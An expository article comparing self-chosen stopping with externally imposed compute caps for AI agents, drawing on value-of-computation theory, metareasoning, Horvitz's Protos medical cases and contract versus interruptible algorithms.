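# Self-chosen and imposed compute budgets for AI agents

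## The two designs and the mixtures between them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser, with little or no human help. Each step uses computation, which takes time and money, so every run needs a rule for when to end. There are two basic designs. With self-chosen stopping, the agent stops when it judges that further computation isn't worth the time and money. With an imposed limit, or cap, someone outside the agent fixes how much a run may use, in tokens, minutes, steps or dollars, and software enforces the limit. Working systems often combine the two.

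Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a web shop charges some customers twice. After half an hour, the agent has read forty files and tried two patches, and one of the three failing tests now passes. It can continue, hand in the partial fix, or give up and report that it could not find the fault. Continuing may take five more minutes or two more hours. To choose well, the agent has to estimate how much compute the remaining work will take, how much progress it has made and how likely it is to succeed. The main question about the two designs is whether these estimates are accurate enough for the agent's own stopping decisions to work better than a limit set without them.

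The question comes from work on human choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that people lack the information and computing capacity to compare every option, and that they often search only until an option reaches an "aspiration level", which economists call satisficing. In one of his examples, a person selling a house must answer each offer before seeing the next, and accepts the first one above a price set beforehand. Simon added in a footnote that this procedure removes the need to estimate explicitly what it would take to get more information. An agent that chooses its own stopping point has to make that estimate. In *Satisficing* (2022), Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs survey the six decades of research that followed and report that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the odds are known, but can do very well when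 they are not.

### What a run consists of, and why its cost is uncertain

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. It can write a request to run the shop's tests, but it cannot run them. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, uses "harness" for the software that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and ends the loop. Some writers call this software a "scaffold", while others use that word for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from. An agent is a model plus a harness, so any test of an agent tests both, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, points out. "The agent stopped" can therefore mean that the model wrote a final answer and asked for no more tools, or that the harness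 did not call the model again.

Models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the token as a unit of account as well as a unit of text, partly because providers bill by the token. It distinguishes input tokens, which carry the user's request, from external tokens, which come back from tools and searches, and from output tokens, which make up the final answer. A reasoning model also writes out intermediate steps, in reasoning tokens, before it answers. It can solve harder problems when it has more computation, an effect that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls inference-time scaling. This effect is the reason to let an agent run longer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, one response may use anywhere from a few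 hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which users do not see but pay for at the output rate.

The length of the reasoning is one unknown, and exploration is another, since a coding agent cannot tell which files matter until it has opened some of them. Chance adds to both, because a model picks its words partly at random and two runs on the same bug can take different paths from an early step. The largest effect comes from re-reading. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the harness sends the whole conversation so far back to the model in every round. If each round adds *a* tokens to that history, then over *n* rounds the model reads *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of old text. With 5,000 new tokens a round, twenty rounds mean 950,000 tokens of re-reading and forty rounds mean 3.9 million. An agent that expects half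 as many rounds as it needs will therefore estimate the re-reading at about a quarter of its true size. Caching, in which the provider stores text the model has already processed, makes the re-reading cheaper but not free.

Bai and colleagues note that users of coding agents have complained about learning a task's cost only after it ends, and about having to pay even if it fails.

### Four ways for a run to end

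**The agent stops when it chooses.** In the shop example, the agent knows most about the state of the work because it has read the files and seen the tests fail. It usually doesn't know what the fix is worth to the developer, or what else the same money could buy. The developer pays for a long run and the agent loses nothing by it, so cost affects the agent's choice only to the extent that its training or instructions make it. Developers can influence the choice while still leaving it to the agent. For example, OpenAI's models accept a "reasoning effort" setting, which ranges from none to extra high on some models, and within a setting the model still thinks longer about harder tasks.

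**The model is cut off by a limit it doesn't know about.** The harness keeps count and ends the run at the cap without warning the model. Whoever set the cap may know the price of tokens and the value of a fix, but had to choose the number before the run began, so nobody who can see the state of the work takes part in the decision. The cap limits the developer's bill, but the developer sometimes pays for a run that was one step from success. How much is lost then depends on the harness. SWE-agent, a research system for repairing software, submits whatever edits exist when a run goes over its dollar budget, according to *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026). According to OpenAI's guide, a cap on output can take effect during the hidden reasoning, so that the user gets a bill and no visible answer. OpenAI advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000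 tokens. SWE-agent is closer to what theorists call an interruptible algorithm, which has a usable answer ready at any moment.

**The agent is told its limit and plans within it.** It then knows both the limit and the work. An outsider still sets the total, but the agent decides how to use it. Like a contract algorithm, which needs its running time in advance, the agent has to know the total before it can plan. The developer still pays, and bears the loss if the agent plans badly. Nabi and colleagues disclose the budget in one line of the agent's instructions, which begins "This task has a total budget of" and gives the number of tokens. In a variant, the agent also gets an updated figure every turn. Under the prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent is told after each step how many tokens it has left and how many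 it just used, and it must announce a figure for the next step and keep to it.

Telling an agent about a limit and enforcing the limit are separate choices. Anthropic's documentation *Task budgets* describes a countdown that the model sees but may overrun, for instance when breaking off an action would do more harm than finishing it. A second setting enforces a hard limit on the length of any single response by truncating it, and Anthropic recommends using both. Nabi and colleagues tested all four combinations of disclosure and enforcement: no cap apart from a distant safety ceiling, an enforced cap that the prompt never mentioned, a stated cap that nothing enforced, and a cap both stated and enforced. Knowing about a limit may itself cause problems. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* mentions a model that wrapped up tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could hold.

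A budget figure also means little without a rule for what counts against it. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a security audit in which the model generates 5,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens in three requests and receives tool results of 2,800 and 1,200 tokens in between. Anthropic's countdown counts each new piece of text once, including tool results, for a total of 19,000. The prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* counts only what the agent writes, which would make the total 15,000. The ledger of Nabi and colleagues counts the full history again at every call, which would bring the total to about 36,000. An agent with a budget of 20,000 tokens would finish with 5,000 left under the prompt's count and 1,000 left under Anthropic's, but would not complete the third request under the ledger.

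**An external controller stops the run.** A separate program watches the run, forecasts its cost or outcome, and ends it if the forecast is worse than a threshold that the program's owner picked. The controller can use records of many earlier runs, which an agent inside a single run normally lacks, but it may have less information than the agent about the particular bug. The developer pays for both the run and the monitoring, and also loses some runs that would have succeeded if the controller hadn't stopped them. Forecasting can start before the agent does. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes a cheap probe that predicts what a new coding task will cost.

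The controller can also base its decision on the agent's own estimate, which mixes the two designs. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays a recorded run up to a given turn and asks the same model to either give lower and upper bounds on the tokens still needed or declare the task impossible. A program outside the run can then stop it if the model declares the task impossible.

### Three decisions and two kinds of budget

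People often use "the budget" to mean several decisions at once: how much compute to use in total, how to divide it (for example, between reading the shop's payment code and testing patches), and when to abandon the task. Lin and colleagues name a closely related set: aborting a hopeless task, asking for more resources, which reopens the question of the total, and allocating resources among sub-goals.

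A cap limits the total compute an agent can use but not how the agent divides it. Under the same cap, one agent might use everything on its first idea while another might keep half in reserve for a second. In Anthropic's settings, "effort" governs how deeply the model reasons at each step, while a separate task budget covers the work of the whole loop.

The decision to abandon a task should depend on what further work is likely to achieve, and the amount already spent does not directly affect it. Suppose a fix is worth $40 to the developer and ten more minutes of work cost $2. If those ten minutes have a 30 percent chance of producing the fix, they are worth $12 on average and the agent should continue. At 3 percent they are worth $1.20, and it should stop, even with most of its budget unspent. Theorists call the expected gain minus the cost the value of computation. A fixed cap is the same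 in both cases, but an agent or a controller can continue in the first and stop in the second if it can distinguish a 30 percent chance from a 3 percent chance.

Agents can also use up resources other than computation. Lin and colleagues separate an internal budget, the tokens that the model's own reasoning and actions consume, from an external budget, the resources that its actions commit in the world. Their example of an external budget is a simulated warehouse where the agent orders stock over 24 weeks, with limits on dollars, weeks and storage space. These limits interact. More stock can bring in more revenue but fills the warehouse, and borrowing helps now but has to be repaid later. Time counts toward both budgets, as minutes of computing in the internal one and weeks of waiting for a delivery in the external one.

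The difference between a token budget and a money budget matters when a run ends. A coding agent that stops thinking loses only the tokens it has used, but if a cap stops a purchasing agent after it places an order and before it arranges storage, its owner is left with goods and nowhere to put them. The two budgets can also conflict, since a tight token limit can cost the owner money if another thousand tokens of thought might have prevented a bad purchase.

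### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's forecasts of success can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match actual success rates. For example, about 70 percent of the tasks to which an agent gives a 70 percent chance of success should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail, whatever the average confidence.

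Two agents each estimate their chances of fixing ten bugs, and each can fix five. Agent A gives every bug a 50 percent chance, so it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Agent B gives 95 percent to the five it will fix and 85 percent to the five it won't. It discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because its estimates add up to nine expected fixes and it fixes only five.

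Suppose each attempt costs $10 and each fix is worth $30. Agent A expects an average return of $15 on every bug, so it attempts all ten and gains $50. Agent B, relying on its own forecasts, also attempts all ten and gains $50. But a controller with records of B's past runs could learn that B fails whenever its forecast is below 90 percent, skip those five bugs and double the gain to $100. No threshold can increase A's gain this way, because A gives every bug the same forecast. However, A is more useful to someone setting the total budget for a batch of work, because its forecasts give the right number of fixes to expect.

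Forecasts of token use raise the same issue, but with ranges instead of probabilities. A range is easy to get right if it is wide enough, so Lin and colleagues score width as well. On a run that succeeds, a range that misses the true number of remaining tokens scores zero. A range that contains it scores 1 minus the range's width divided by the true number, with a minimum of zero. If 40,000 tokens remain, a forecast of 35,000 to 45,000 scores 0.75 and one of 30,000 to 50,000 scores 0.5. A forecast of 20,000 to 60,000 scores zero, although it is correct. They separately score whether the model can tell feasible tasks from impossible ones. This is close to discrimination, but the model has to give a verdict instead of a probability. Agent B would do badly on that test if it called every bug with better than even odds feasible, even though it ranks the ten bugs perfectly.

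## The theory of an agent that decides when to stop thinking

How accurate an agent's forecasts need to be depends on what the agent does with them. Decision theorists studied this question decades before anyone built a language model. In 1952 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished Type I rationality, which means following the axioms of decision theory regardless of the time and effort reasoning takes, from Type II rationality, which takes that time and effort into account. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) used Type II rationality as a basis for designing programs that have to act under time pressure.

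Turning the notion into a calculation required a result from decision analysis. In 1966 Ronald Howard showed how to calculate the most a decision maker should pay for a fact, which is the amount by which she can expect it to improve her decision. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, credit Matheson with extending the idea from information to computation in 1968, and note that Good independently proposed it for chess programs. A classical game program searches lines of play in a fixed order down to a fixed depth, which is a small imposed limit, and wastes effort on lines that could never affect its move. Good wanted the program to search where the search might improve its choice.

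In the late 1980s, Horvitz and his colleagues at Stanford applied the idea to medical decisions. Around the same time, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald modelled the choice of computations as a sequence of decisions and tested their method on the board game Othello.

### The value of a computation

The value of a computation is its expected gain minus the value of the time and other resources it uses. The expected gain is the expected value of the option the agent would choose after the computation, averaged over the results it might give, minus the expected value of the option the agent would choose now.

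Horvitz and colleagues illustrate this with a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program has to recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, waiting risks a cardiac arrest. If she isn't but is ventilated anyway, doctors may need a long time to wean her off the machine, and she could catch pneumonia meanwhile. The program can keep refining its estimate of the probability of respiratory failure. In a typical run on a medical network of 37 variables, the range of possible answers halved about every 36 seconds. But this refinement delays treatment. The program should stop and act once no further amount of computing would help her more than the delay would harm her.

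Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which is worth 10, and option B, which is worth 16 with probability 0.3 and 4 otherwise. On average B is worth 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 4 = 7.6, so an agent that must choose now should take A. Now suppose a computation would reveal B's value. With probability 0.3 the agent would switch to B and get 16, and otherwise it would keep A and get 10. The expected value rises from 10 to 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.8, a gain of 1.8. The agent should perform the computation only if the time and compute it uses are worth less than that.

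All of the gain comes from the 30 percent of cases in which the result changes the choice. A computation that cannot change the choice is worth nothing, however much the agent would learn from it. In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2027) proves that an agent that always picks the most informative computation can end up with an arbitrarily small share of the available value. His proof uses two unknown bits that an agent has to guess. Suppose the first is a fair coin flip with a very small penalty for a wrong guess, and the second is 1 only one time in ten but has a penalty a hundred times as large. Looking up the first bit yields about twice as much information, but looking up the second is worth twenty times as much. A coding agent makes the same mistake when it opens files because they are unfamiliar, even though none of them could change its patch.

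The calculation also depends on the probability the agent uses. Suppose B's chance of being worth 16 is still 0.3, but the agent believes it is 0.5. The agent now values both options at 10 and expects 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 = 13 after the computation, for a gain of 3. If the computation uses compute worth 2, the agent runs it and expects to come out 1 ahead. The true gain is only 1.8, so on average the agent comes out 0.2 behind. Any compute cap below 2 would have left this agent better off, even if the person who set the cap knew nothing about B.

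### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

Most thinking takes more than one step, and each result affects what is worth computing next. Hay and colleagues therefore treat thinking as a decision problem in its own right. They call it the metalevel decision problem, as opposed to the object-level problem of what to do in the world. Its parts are:

- **States.** A state is what the agent believes, given the results of all its computations so far.
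- **Actions.** The agent can perform any available computation, or it can stop.
- **Rewards.** Each computation has a reward of −*c*, where *c* is its cost. Stopping has a reward equal to the expected value of the option that then looks best.

The value of a stopping policy is the expected value of the option the agent finally chooses minus *c* times the expected value of *N*, the number of computations it performs before stopping. The best policy maximizes this difference by comparing, at every state, stopping now with computing once more and then continuing optimally. In Tuisov's exact statement of the resulting rule, the agent should stop when no available computation has a positive value, where that value takes into account everything the agent might compute afterwards.

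The same framework can represent an imposed limit. In Tuisov's fixed-budget version, which models an agent with a disclosed budget, the state also records how much of the budget remains, and the agent can choose only computations that fit within it. This agent has no reason to save, since unused budget adds no reward, whereas an agent penalized for each computation must weigh every step against the penalty. An agent cut off by a limit it doesn't know about is solving the wrong problem, because it values computations partly for the later steps they make possible, and the harness may stop it before it can take those steps.

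### Why looking one step ahead fails

Many programs value each computation as if it were the last one before the decision, because working out everything that might follow from it takes a lot of work. Researchers call this the myopic or greedy rule.

A myopic agent fails, for example, when option A is still worth 10 and B is worth 16 if it passes two independent checks and 4 otherwise. B has a 50 percent chance of passing each check, and each check reduces the agent's payoff by 0.5. At the start, B has a 25 percent chance of passing both, so it is worth 7 on average and the agent prefers A. If B fails the first check, the agent keeps A. If B passes, its chance of being worth 16 rises to 50 percent and its expected value rises to 10, which only ties with A. Since neither result improves the choice, a myopic agent sees no gain from the first check, skips it and settles for 10.

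An agent that plans ahead does better. Each check subtracts 0.5 from its payoff. It runs the first check and stops if B fails. If B passes, it runs the second, after which it has an even chance of getting 16 instead of 10. So once B has passed the first check, the agent can expect 13 − 0.5 = 12.5. The whole plan is worth −0.5 + 0.5 × 12.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.75, a net gain of 0.75. An agent that committed to both checks at the start would gain only 0.5, so the option to stop halfway accounts for 0.25 of the gain. A budget that covered only one check would be useless, since one check never changes the decision.

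Tuisov points out that in a search through a tree of possibilities, a step can be valuable only because of the further steps it makes possible. Agents that work with tools often take such steps. For example, reproducing a bug doesn't fix it, but without a reproduction the agent can't tell whether a patch works.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule calls for another computation, the best policy does too, so a myopic agent with correct beliefs may stop too early but never too late. They also prove a partial converse, that stopping is right if the myopic rule would stop now and in every state the agent could reach from here. The two-check example fails this condition because a myopic agent would skip the first check but would run the second if the first were already done.

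How much the myopic rule loses depends on the task. According to *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017), the rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. The paper also tests a task without that guarantee, in which an agent could gather up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence, with a penalty for each, before making a yes-or-no prediction. A policy trained in advance did between 7 and 36 percent better than the myopic rule at every penalty for which the best policy gathered more than one piece. By contrast, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (Horvitz, 1990) mentions a 1968 study by Gorry and Barnett of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, in which looking further ahead made no significant difference to accuracy.

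### When the best policy stops

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy stops with probability one, because any policy with an infinite expected number of computations has an infinitely negative value. They also prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the amount each computation subtracts from the agent's payoff. In the two-check example, knowing for certain what B is worth would raise the expected value from 10 to 11.5, so perfect information is worth 1.5. Each check subtracts 0.5, so the bound is three checks. The best policy makes 1.5 checks on average.

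The bound applies to the average and not to each run. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the best policy has no maximum number of computations. One option succeeds half the time. The other's success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds, and the agent can simulate this option at a small cost. The decision to continue depends only on the number of simulated successes minus the number of failures. For a suitably low cost, the best policy continues while this difference is −1, 0 or 1. Two simulations in a row cancel out with probability 2 × ⅔ × ⅓ = 4/9, which returns the difference to its earlier value, and this can happen any number of times. An unlucky agent that follows the best policy can therefore run simulations whose total cost exceeds the value of the decision.

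Such long runs are rare, however. The chance that the agent is still undecided after ten simulations is (4/9)⁵, or about 1.7 percent. A cap of ten would cut short very few runs, although stopping would be a mistake in each of them.

In other problems, the best policy does have a maximum number of simulations, which can be calculated. Suppose one option has a known success rate λ, the agent starts with no idea of the other's success rate (every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely), and each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by *c*, measured as a fraction of the value of a success. Then the best policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3 simulations. If λ is one half and *c* is 0.01, the maximum is 22. A developer could cap such an agent at 22 simulations without reducing its expected payoff, and an agent that chooses when to stop can improve on the cap only by stopping earlier.

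### Protos and decisions in intensive care

Horvitz built a program, Protos, to test these ideas on urgent medical decisions. Protos uses a belief network, a graph of diseases and symptoms with the probabilities that connect them. An exact calculation can take a long time, so Protos divides it into subproblems and solves them one by one. Each solution narrows the range that must contain the exact probability of a disease. Between subproblems, Protos estimates the value of continuing. It stops when the whole range lies on one side of the probability at which the best treatment changes, since more work could not alter the decision. It also stops when the expected harm from delay exceeds the expected benefit of a better estimate.

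One patient had very low blood pressure, a racing heart and too little oxygen in the blood. The cause could be a loss of blood volume, which is treated by giving fluids, or a failing left ventricle, which is treated by removing them, so a mistake could be fatal. Protos solved one of 108 subproblems and recommended fluids after 9 seconds. Horvitz valued that action at 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The complete calculation would have led to the same treatment after 865 seconds, but the delay would have reduced its value to 0.66.

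The table shows this case and four others from Horvitz's dissertation. The last column gives the value of acting immediately on the exact answer, as an infinitely fast computer could.

| Case | Protos acted after | Protos | Complete calculation | Instant exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, first patient | 9 seconds | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Low blood pressure, second patient | 89 seconds | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
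| Second patient, delay more harmful if the ventricle is failing | 113 seconds | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Pneumonia or heart failure, urgent | 25 seconds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Pneumonia or heart failure, less urgent | nearly the full calculation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the second patient, Protos recommended fluids, although an instant exact analysis would have favoured treating the ventricle. Its estimate of the value of continuing fell to zero at 89 seconds, and it did not look far enough ahead to detect that the value would become positive again at about 120 seconds. When Horvitz doubled the rate at which delay harms a patient with a failing ventricle, Protos ran for 24 seconds longer and recommended the opposite treatment. In the last case, Protos did no better than the complete calculation would have done.

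Horvitz presents these cases as demonstrations. He exaggerated the stakes and the harm from delay, because physicians usually have more time and the medical networks of the day were too small to strain the method. He compared Protos with finishing the calculation and with a simpler rule that acts as soon as the range clears the treatment threshold, but not with the obvious alternative, a fixed time limit. For the first patient, a limit of ten seconds would have done about as well as Protos. The cases are good evidence that stopping early can be better than finishing, but they don't show that Protos is better than a fixed limit, which can also stop a program early.

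### The cost of deciding how long to think

Protos used some of the patient's time to estimate whether to use more. This leads to the main objection to the theory. If an agent should account for the time it spends thinking about what to do, it should also account for the time it spends thinking about how long to think, and then for the time it spends thinking about that. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes the argument formally. If an agent subtracts a penalty from a policy's utility for the computation needed to evaluate the policy, it gets a new utility. Evaluating the new utility also takes computation, so the agent should subtract a penalty for that too. The paper accepts metareasoning as a model of some tasks, such as allocating resources beforehand, but rejects it as a general account of limited rationality.

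Even one level of this can use up the whole gain. In the two-check example, suppose that working out whether a check is worthwhile subtracts *d* from the agent's gain. The agent does this before the first check, and again before the second if B passes the first. It therefore makes 1.5 evaluations on average, which reduces the net gain from 0.75 to 0.75 − 1.5*d*. If *d* is 0.5, the same amount that the check itself subtracts, the net gain is zero.

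Deciding optimally when to stop thinking can be tractable by the standards of complexity theory and still be impractical. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) studies an agent that runs a planning algorithm and has to decide when to stop planning and act. It proves that metareasoning takes at most polynomially more time than running the planner. For example, if the planner needs *n* steps, metareasoning might need *n*² or *n*³, but not 2ⁿ. The paper still calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". The extra time is too much to ignore, so the agent has to decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which starts the regress. The agent also needs to know how the planner's answers will change as the planner runs. If it doesn't, it has to learn this by simulating the planner, which is the work it was trying to avoid.

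The problem is harder for an agent with many possible computations. With 20 possible checks, there are more than a million sets of checks to consider, even before the agent considers their order. Horvitz describes the general analysis as intractable for this reason. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, examine the computational hardness of basic forms of metareasoning. A problem is hard in this sense when, under standard assumptions, no method can solve every instance of it quickly. Tuisov similarly says that, in search, finding the ideal allocation of computation is generally as difficult as solving the original problem.

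An agent can do without the ideal allocation, though, if finding a rough one takes little enough computation. Horvitz argues that the regress worries people because they assume that deciding how long to think must be as complex as the problem itself. He thinks it is often much simpler, and that one level of metareasoning that uses little computation gives most of the benefit. He also reports that in his models, small inaccuracies in the metareasoning rarely changed the decision to stop. That finding covers errors in the calculation, not errors in the inputs. A different figure for the harm from delay could reverse the treatment, as the second patient shows.

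Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, give an example of metareasoning that takes little time. They divide an agent's time into three parts: executing a solution, planning how to execute it faster, and deciding how to split time between the two. They treat the third part as a small constant because, in their models, a formula gives the split.

Suppose that a solver closes the gap to a complete answer at a rate of 0.1 per second, so that after *t* seconds it has achieved 1 − e^(−0.1*t*) of the full value. It needs 23 seconds to reach 90 percent. Now suppose that each second of planning raises the rate by 0.05. The condition that Horvitz and Breese derive implies that the agent should plan for 4.8 seconds and then execute for 6.8, which cuts the total time to 11.6 seconds. If a second of planning raises the rate by less than about 0.004, the agent should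 not plan at all.

The regress ends here because someone already knows the solver's rate and how much planning improves it. Horvitz and Breese take these quantities as given and leave measuring them to separate work. An engineer can measure them for a belief network that runs the same kind of calculation every day, but it is much less clear how anyone would measure them for a coding agent with an unfamiliar bug.

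In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) model a decision maker who chooses an algorithm and whose payoff depends on both the algorithm's answer and the computation it uses. In their first example, someone has to say whether a given number is prime. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. Many people would pass on all but the easiest numbers. Standard decision theory can't represent this choice properly, because whether a number is prime is a mathematical fact, and an ideal reasoner would give it a probability of 0 or 1. Halpern and Pass therefore let the decision maker be uncertain about mathematical facts, an algorithm's running time and the quality of its output.

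In a variant of the example, the value of a better algorithm depends heavily on the decision maker's beliefs about the problem, even with the same computer and budget. The numbers now go up to 2⁴⁰, a correct answer is worth 10, a pass is worth 1, and the decision maker can run only about a million steps. If the numbers are random, a program that always answers "not prime" does almost as well as a perfect one, because primes are rare. If primes and non-primes are equally common, the best available program may do little better than passing, so learning of a fast and reliable algorithm would be worth close to 9.

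Halpern and Pass concede that the regress affects their framework too. They assume that the decision maker can assign a probability to an event such as a program halting within 10,000 steps, and they acknowledge that calculating this probability takes computation. They also notice that it matters when the decision maker chooses the algorithm. If the decision maker sees the number before choosing a program, the best program simply prints the right answer for that number. Running it takes almost no time, but the difficulty has moved to choosing it. If the decision maker has to choose before seeing the number, the program must be able to handle every number that might come up, so running it takes a meaningful amount of computation.

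### Choosing the stopping rule in advance

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give a general answer to the regress, which is to have the designer choose the agent's program in advance, given the machine that will run it and the tasks it will meet. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on that machine and those tasks. Because the designer chooses the stopping rule beforehand, the agent can follow it without proving at every step that its stopping decisions are right.

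In the two-check example, the designer can work out the best plan once and install it: run the first check, run the second if the first passes, and otherwise take A. The agent then keeps the full 0.75 because it uses no resources to evaluate checks. A program may still include some metareasoning, as Protos does, but only if the benefit outweighs the time it takes. Russell and Subramanian claim that bounded optimality is desirable in practice and that designers can construct programs that provably have it. They add a weaker version, asymptotic bounded optimality, which may be easier to achieve.

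This reply settles the logical problem but leaves the practical one to the designer, who has to search through possible programs and predict the tasks. Horvitz had already pointed out that rules worked out in advance give up the best treatment of each problem for good average results on a large class of problems. A rule that is ideal for one mix of tasks may work poorly when the mix changes.

Callaway and colleagues show that a computer can do some of the designer's work. The exact value of a computation is hard to calculate but easy to bound. It should be at least the gain from computing once and then deciding, and at most the gain from perfect information. Their program estimates the value as a weighted mix of such quantities, minus a multiple of the penalty for computing, and finds good weights by trial and error. For the yes-or-no prediction task, it tried 500 settings of the weights,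 with 2,500 simulated runs for each. The resulting policy scored at most 5.2 percent below the best possible policy, and the difference was statistically significant only at the smallest penalties. The task was small enough for the researchers to calculate the best policy exactly, and they trained and tested on the same kind of problem. Other researchers have since built the value of computation into the rewards used to train language models, and psychologists have tested whether people's thinking follows the theory.

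Under bounded optimality, the best program does at least as well as the best cap, because a program that thinks for 30 steps and then acts is one of the programs a designer could choose. This guarantee holds only if the designer can find the best program. It doesn't cover a choice between a simple cap and a stopping rule that relies on doubtful estimates. Designers can also combine a cap with a stopping rule. In the experiment by Callaway and colleagues, the policy chose when to stop, but the 30th action had to be a decision.

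### What the theory assumes about the agent's estimates

In the metalevel decision problem, the reward for stopping is the value the agent expects from its chosen option. Callaway and colleagues note in a footnote that this equals the true expected reward if the agent's model is unbiased. The mathematics therefore assumes an accurate agent. If the agent is overconfident, the policy that looks best to it maximizes a reward it will not receive.

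In the earlier choice between A and B, the computation that reveals B's value now subtracts 1 from the payoff. The true probability that B is worth 16 is 0.3, so the agent should perform the computation and can expect 11.8 − 1 = 10.8. An agent that believes the probability is *p* expects the computation to gain it, before the deduction, 6*p* if *p* is below one half and 6(1 − *p*) if it is above. It will therefore compute whenever *p* lies between 1/6 and 5/6, and a wrong belief within that range does no harm. An agent that believes the probability is 0.1 skips the computation, takes A and gets 10, a loss of 0.8. An agent that believes it is 0.9 also skips the computation, but takes B, which is worth 7.6 on average, and loses 3.2. The second loss is larger because overconfidence in B leads the agent to take the worse option without checking.

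Underestimating the penalty for delay also does more harm than overestimating it. In one of Horvitz and Breese's examples, a solver again closes the gap at a rate of 0.1 per second, and each second of delay subtracts 0.04 from the value of the result. The best stopping time is 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If the penalty is 0.08 per second, the best time falls to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. An agent that assumes the lower penalty when the higher one is true runs for 9.16 seconds and ends with a net value of about −0.13, so it would have done better not to start. An agent that makes the opposite mistake stops after 2.23 seconds and gets about 0.11, which is still positive but only about half of the available 0.23.

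The theory also requires the agent to have a model that predicts what computations will do before it runs them. Tuisov lists this as a limitation of the whole approach and notes that a wrong model can rank computations wrongly. A coding agent, for example, would have to forecast how likely the next test or file is to change its patch. Hay and colleagues also assume the same fixed penalty for every computation, which they acknowledge is a simplification. An agent that re-reads its whole history every round uses more compute per step as the run goes on.

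Tuisov's version of the theory covers only computations that leave the world unchanged until the agent stops. It applies to an agent that reads code and runs tests in a sandbox, but not to a purchasing agent, whose orders take effect before it stops.

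## The theory of limits set from outside

An agent can work under an outside limit without forecasting anything, so errors in its estimates do less harm. The result depends more on whether the agent knows the limit and on how well the limit was chosen.

In *Composing Real-Time Systems* (1991), Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein distinguished contract algorithms from interruptible ones. A contract algorithm needs its running time in advance and may return nothing useful if stopped early, while an interruptible algorithm always has an answer ready. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) gives dynamic programming as a typical source of contract algorithms. Such a program fills in a large table of partial results, and its answer may be useless if time runs out before it reaches the important entries. Hill climbing,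 which starts from some solution and keeps improving it, is interruptible.

A coding agent can work like a contract algorithm or an interruptible one. If it plans a rewrite of a shop's payment code that will take 100,000 tokens, stopping it at 60,000 may leave code that doesn't run. If it makes one small tested repair after another, stopping it loses only the repair in progress. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) write in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* that interruptible algorithms are more convenient to use, but contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain.

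### The factor of four

A designer can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly, for longer each time, and keeping the answer from the longest finished run. Russell and Zilberstein proposed runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which end at times 1, 3, 7 and 15. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends. An interruption just before time 15 wastes the run of length 8 and leaves only the result of the run of length 4. A program given the limit in advance could have made a single run of almost 15, which is almost 3.75 times as long. An interruption just before time 31 leaves the result of the run of length 8, for a ratio of almost 3.9. The ratio approaches 4 as the runs get longer but never reaches it.

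Researchers call this worst-case ratio the acceleration ratio because a processor that many times faster would make up for not knowing the limit. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that no schedule on a single processor has a ratio below 4. Bernstein and colleagues later gave a proof that covers any number of processors and is short when there is only one.

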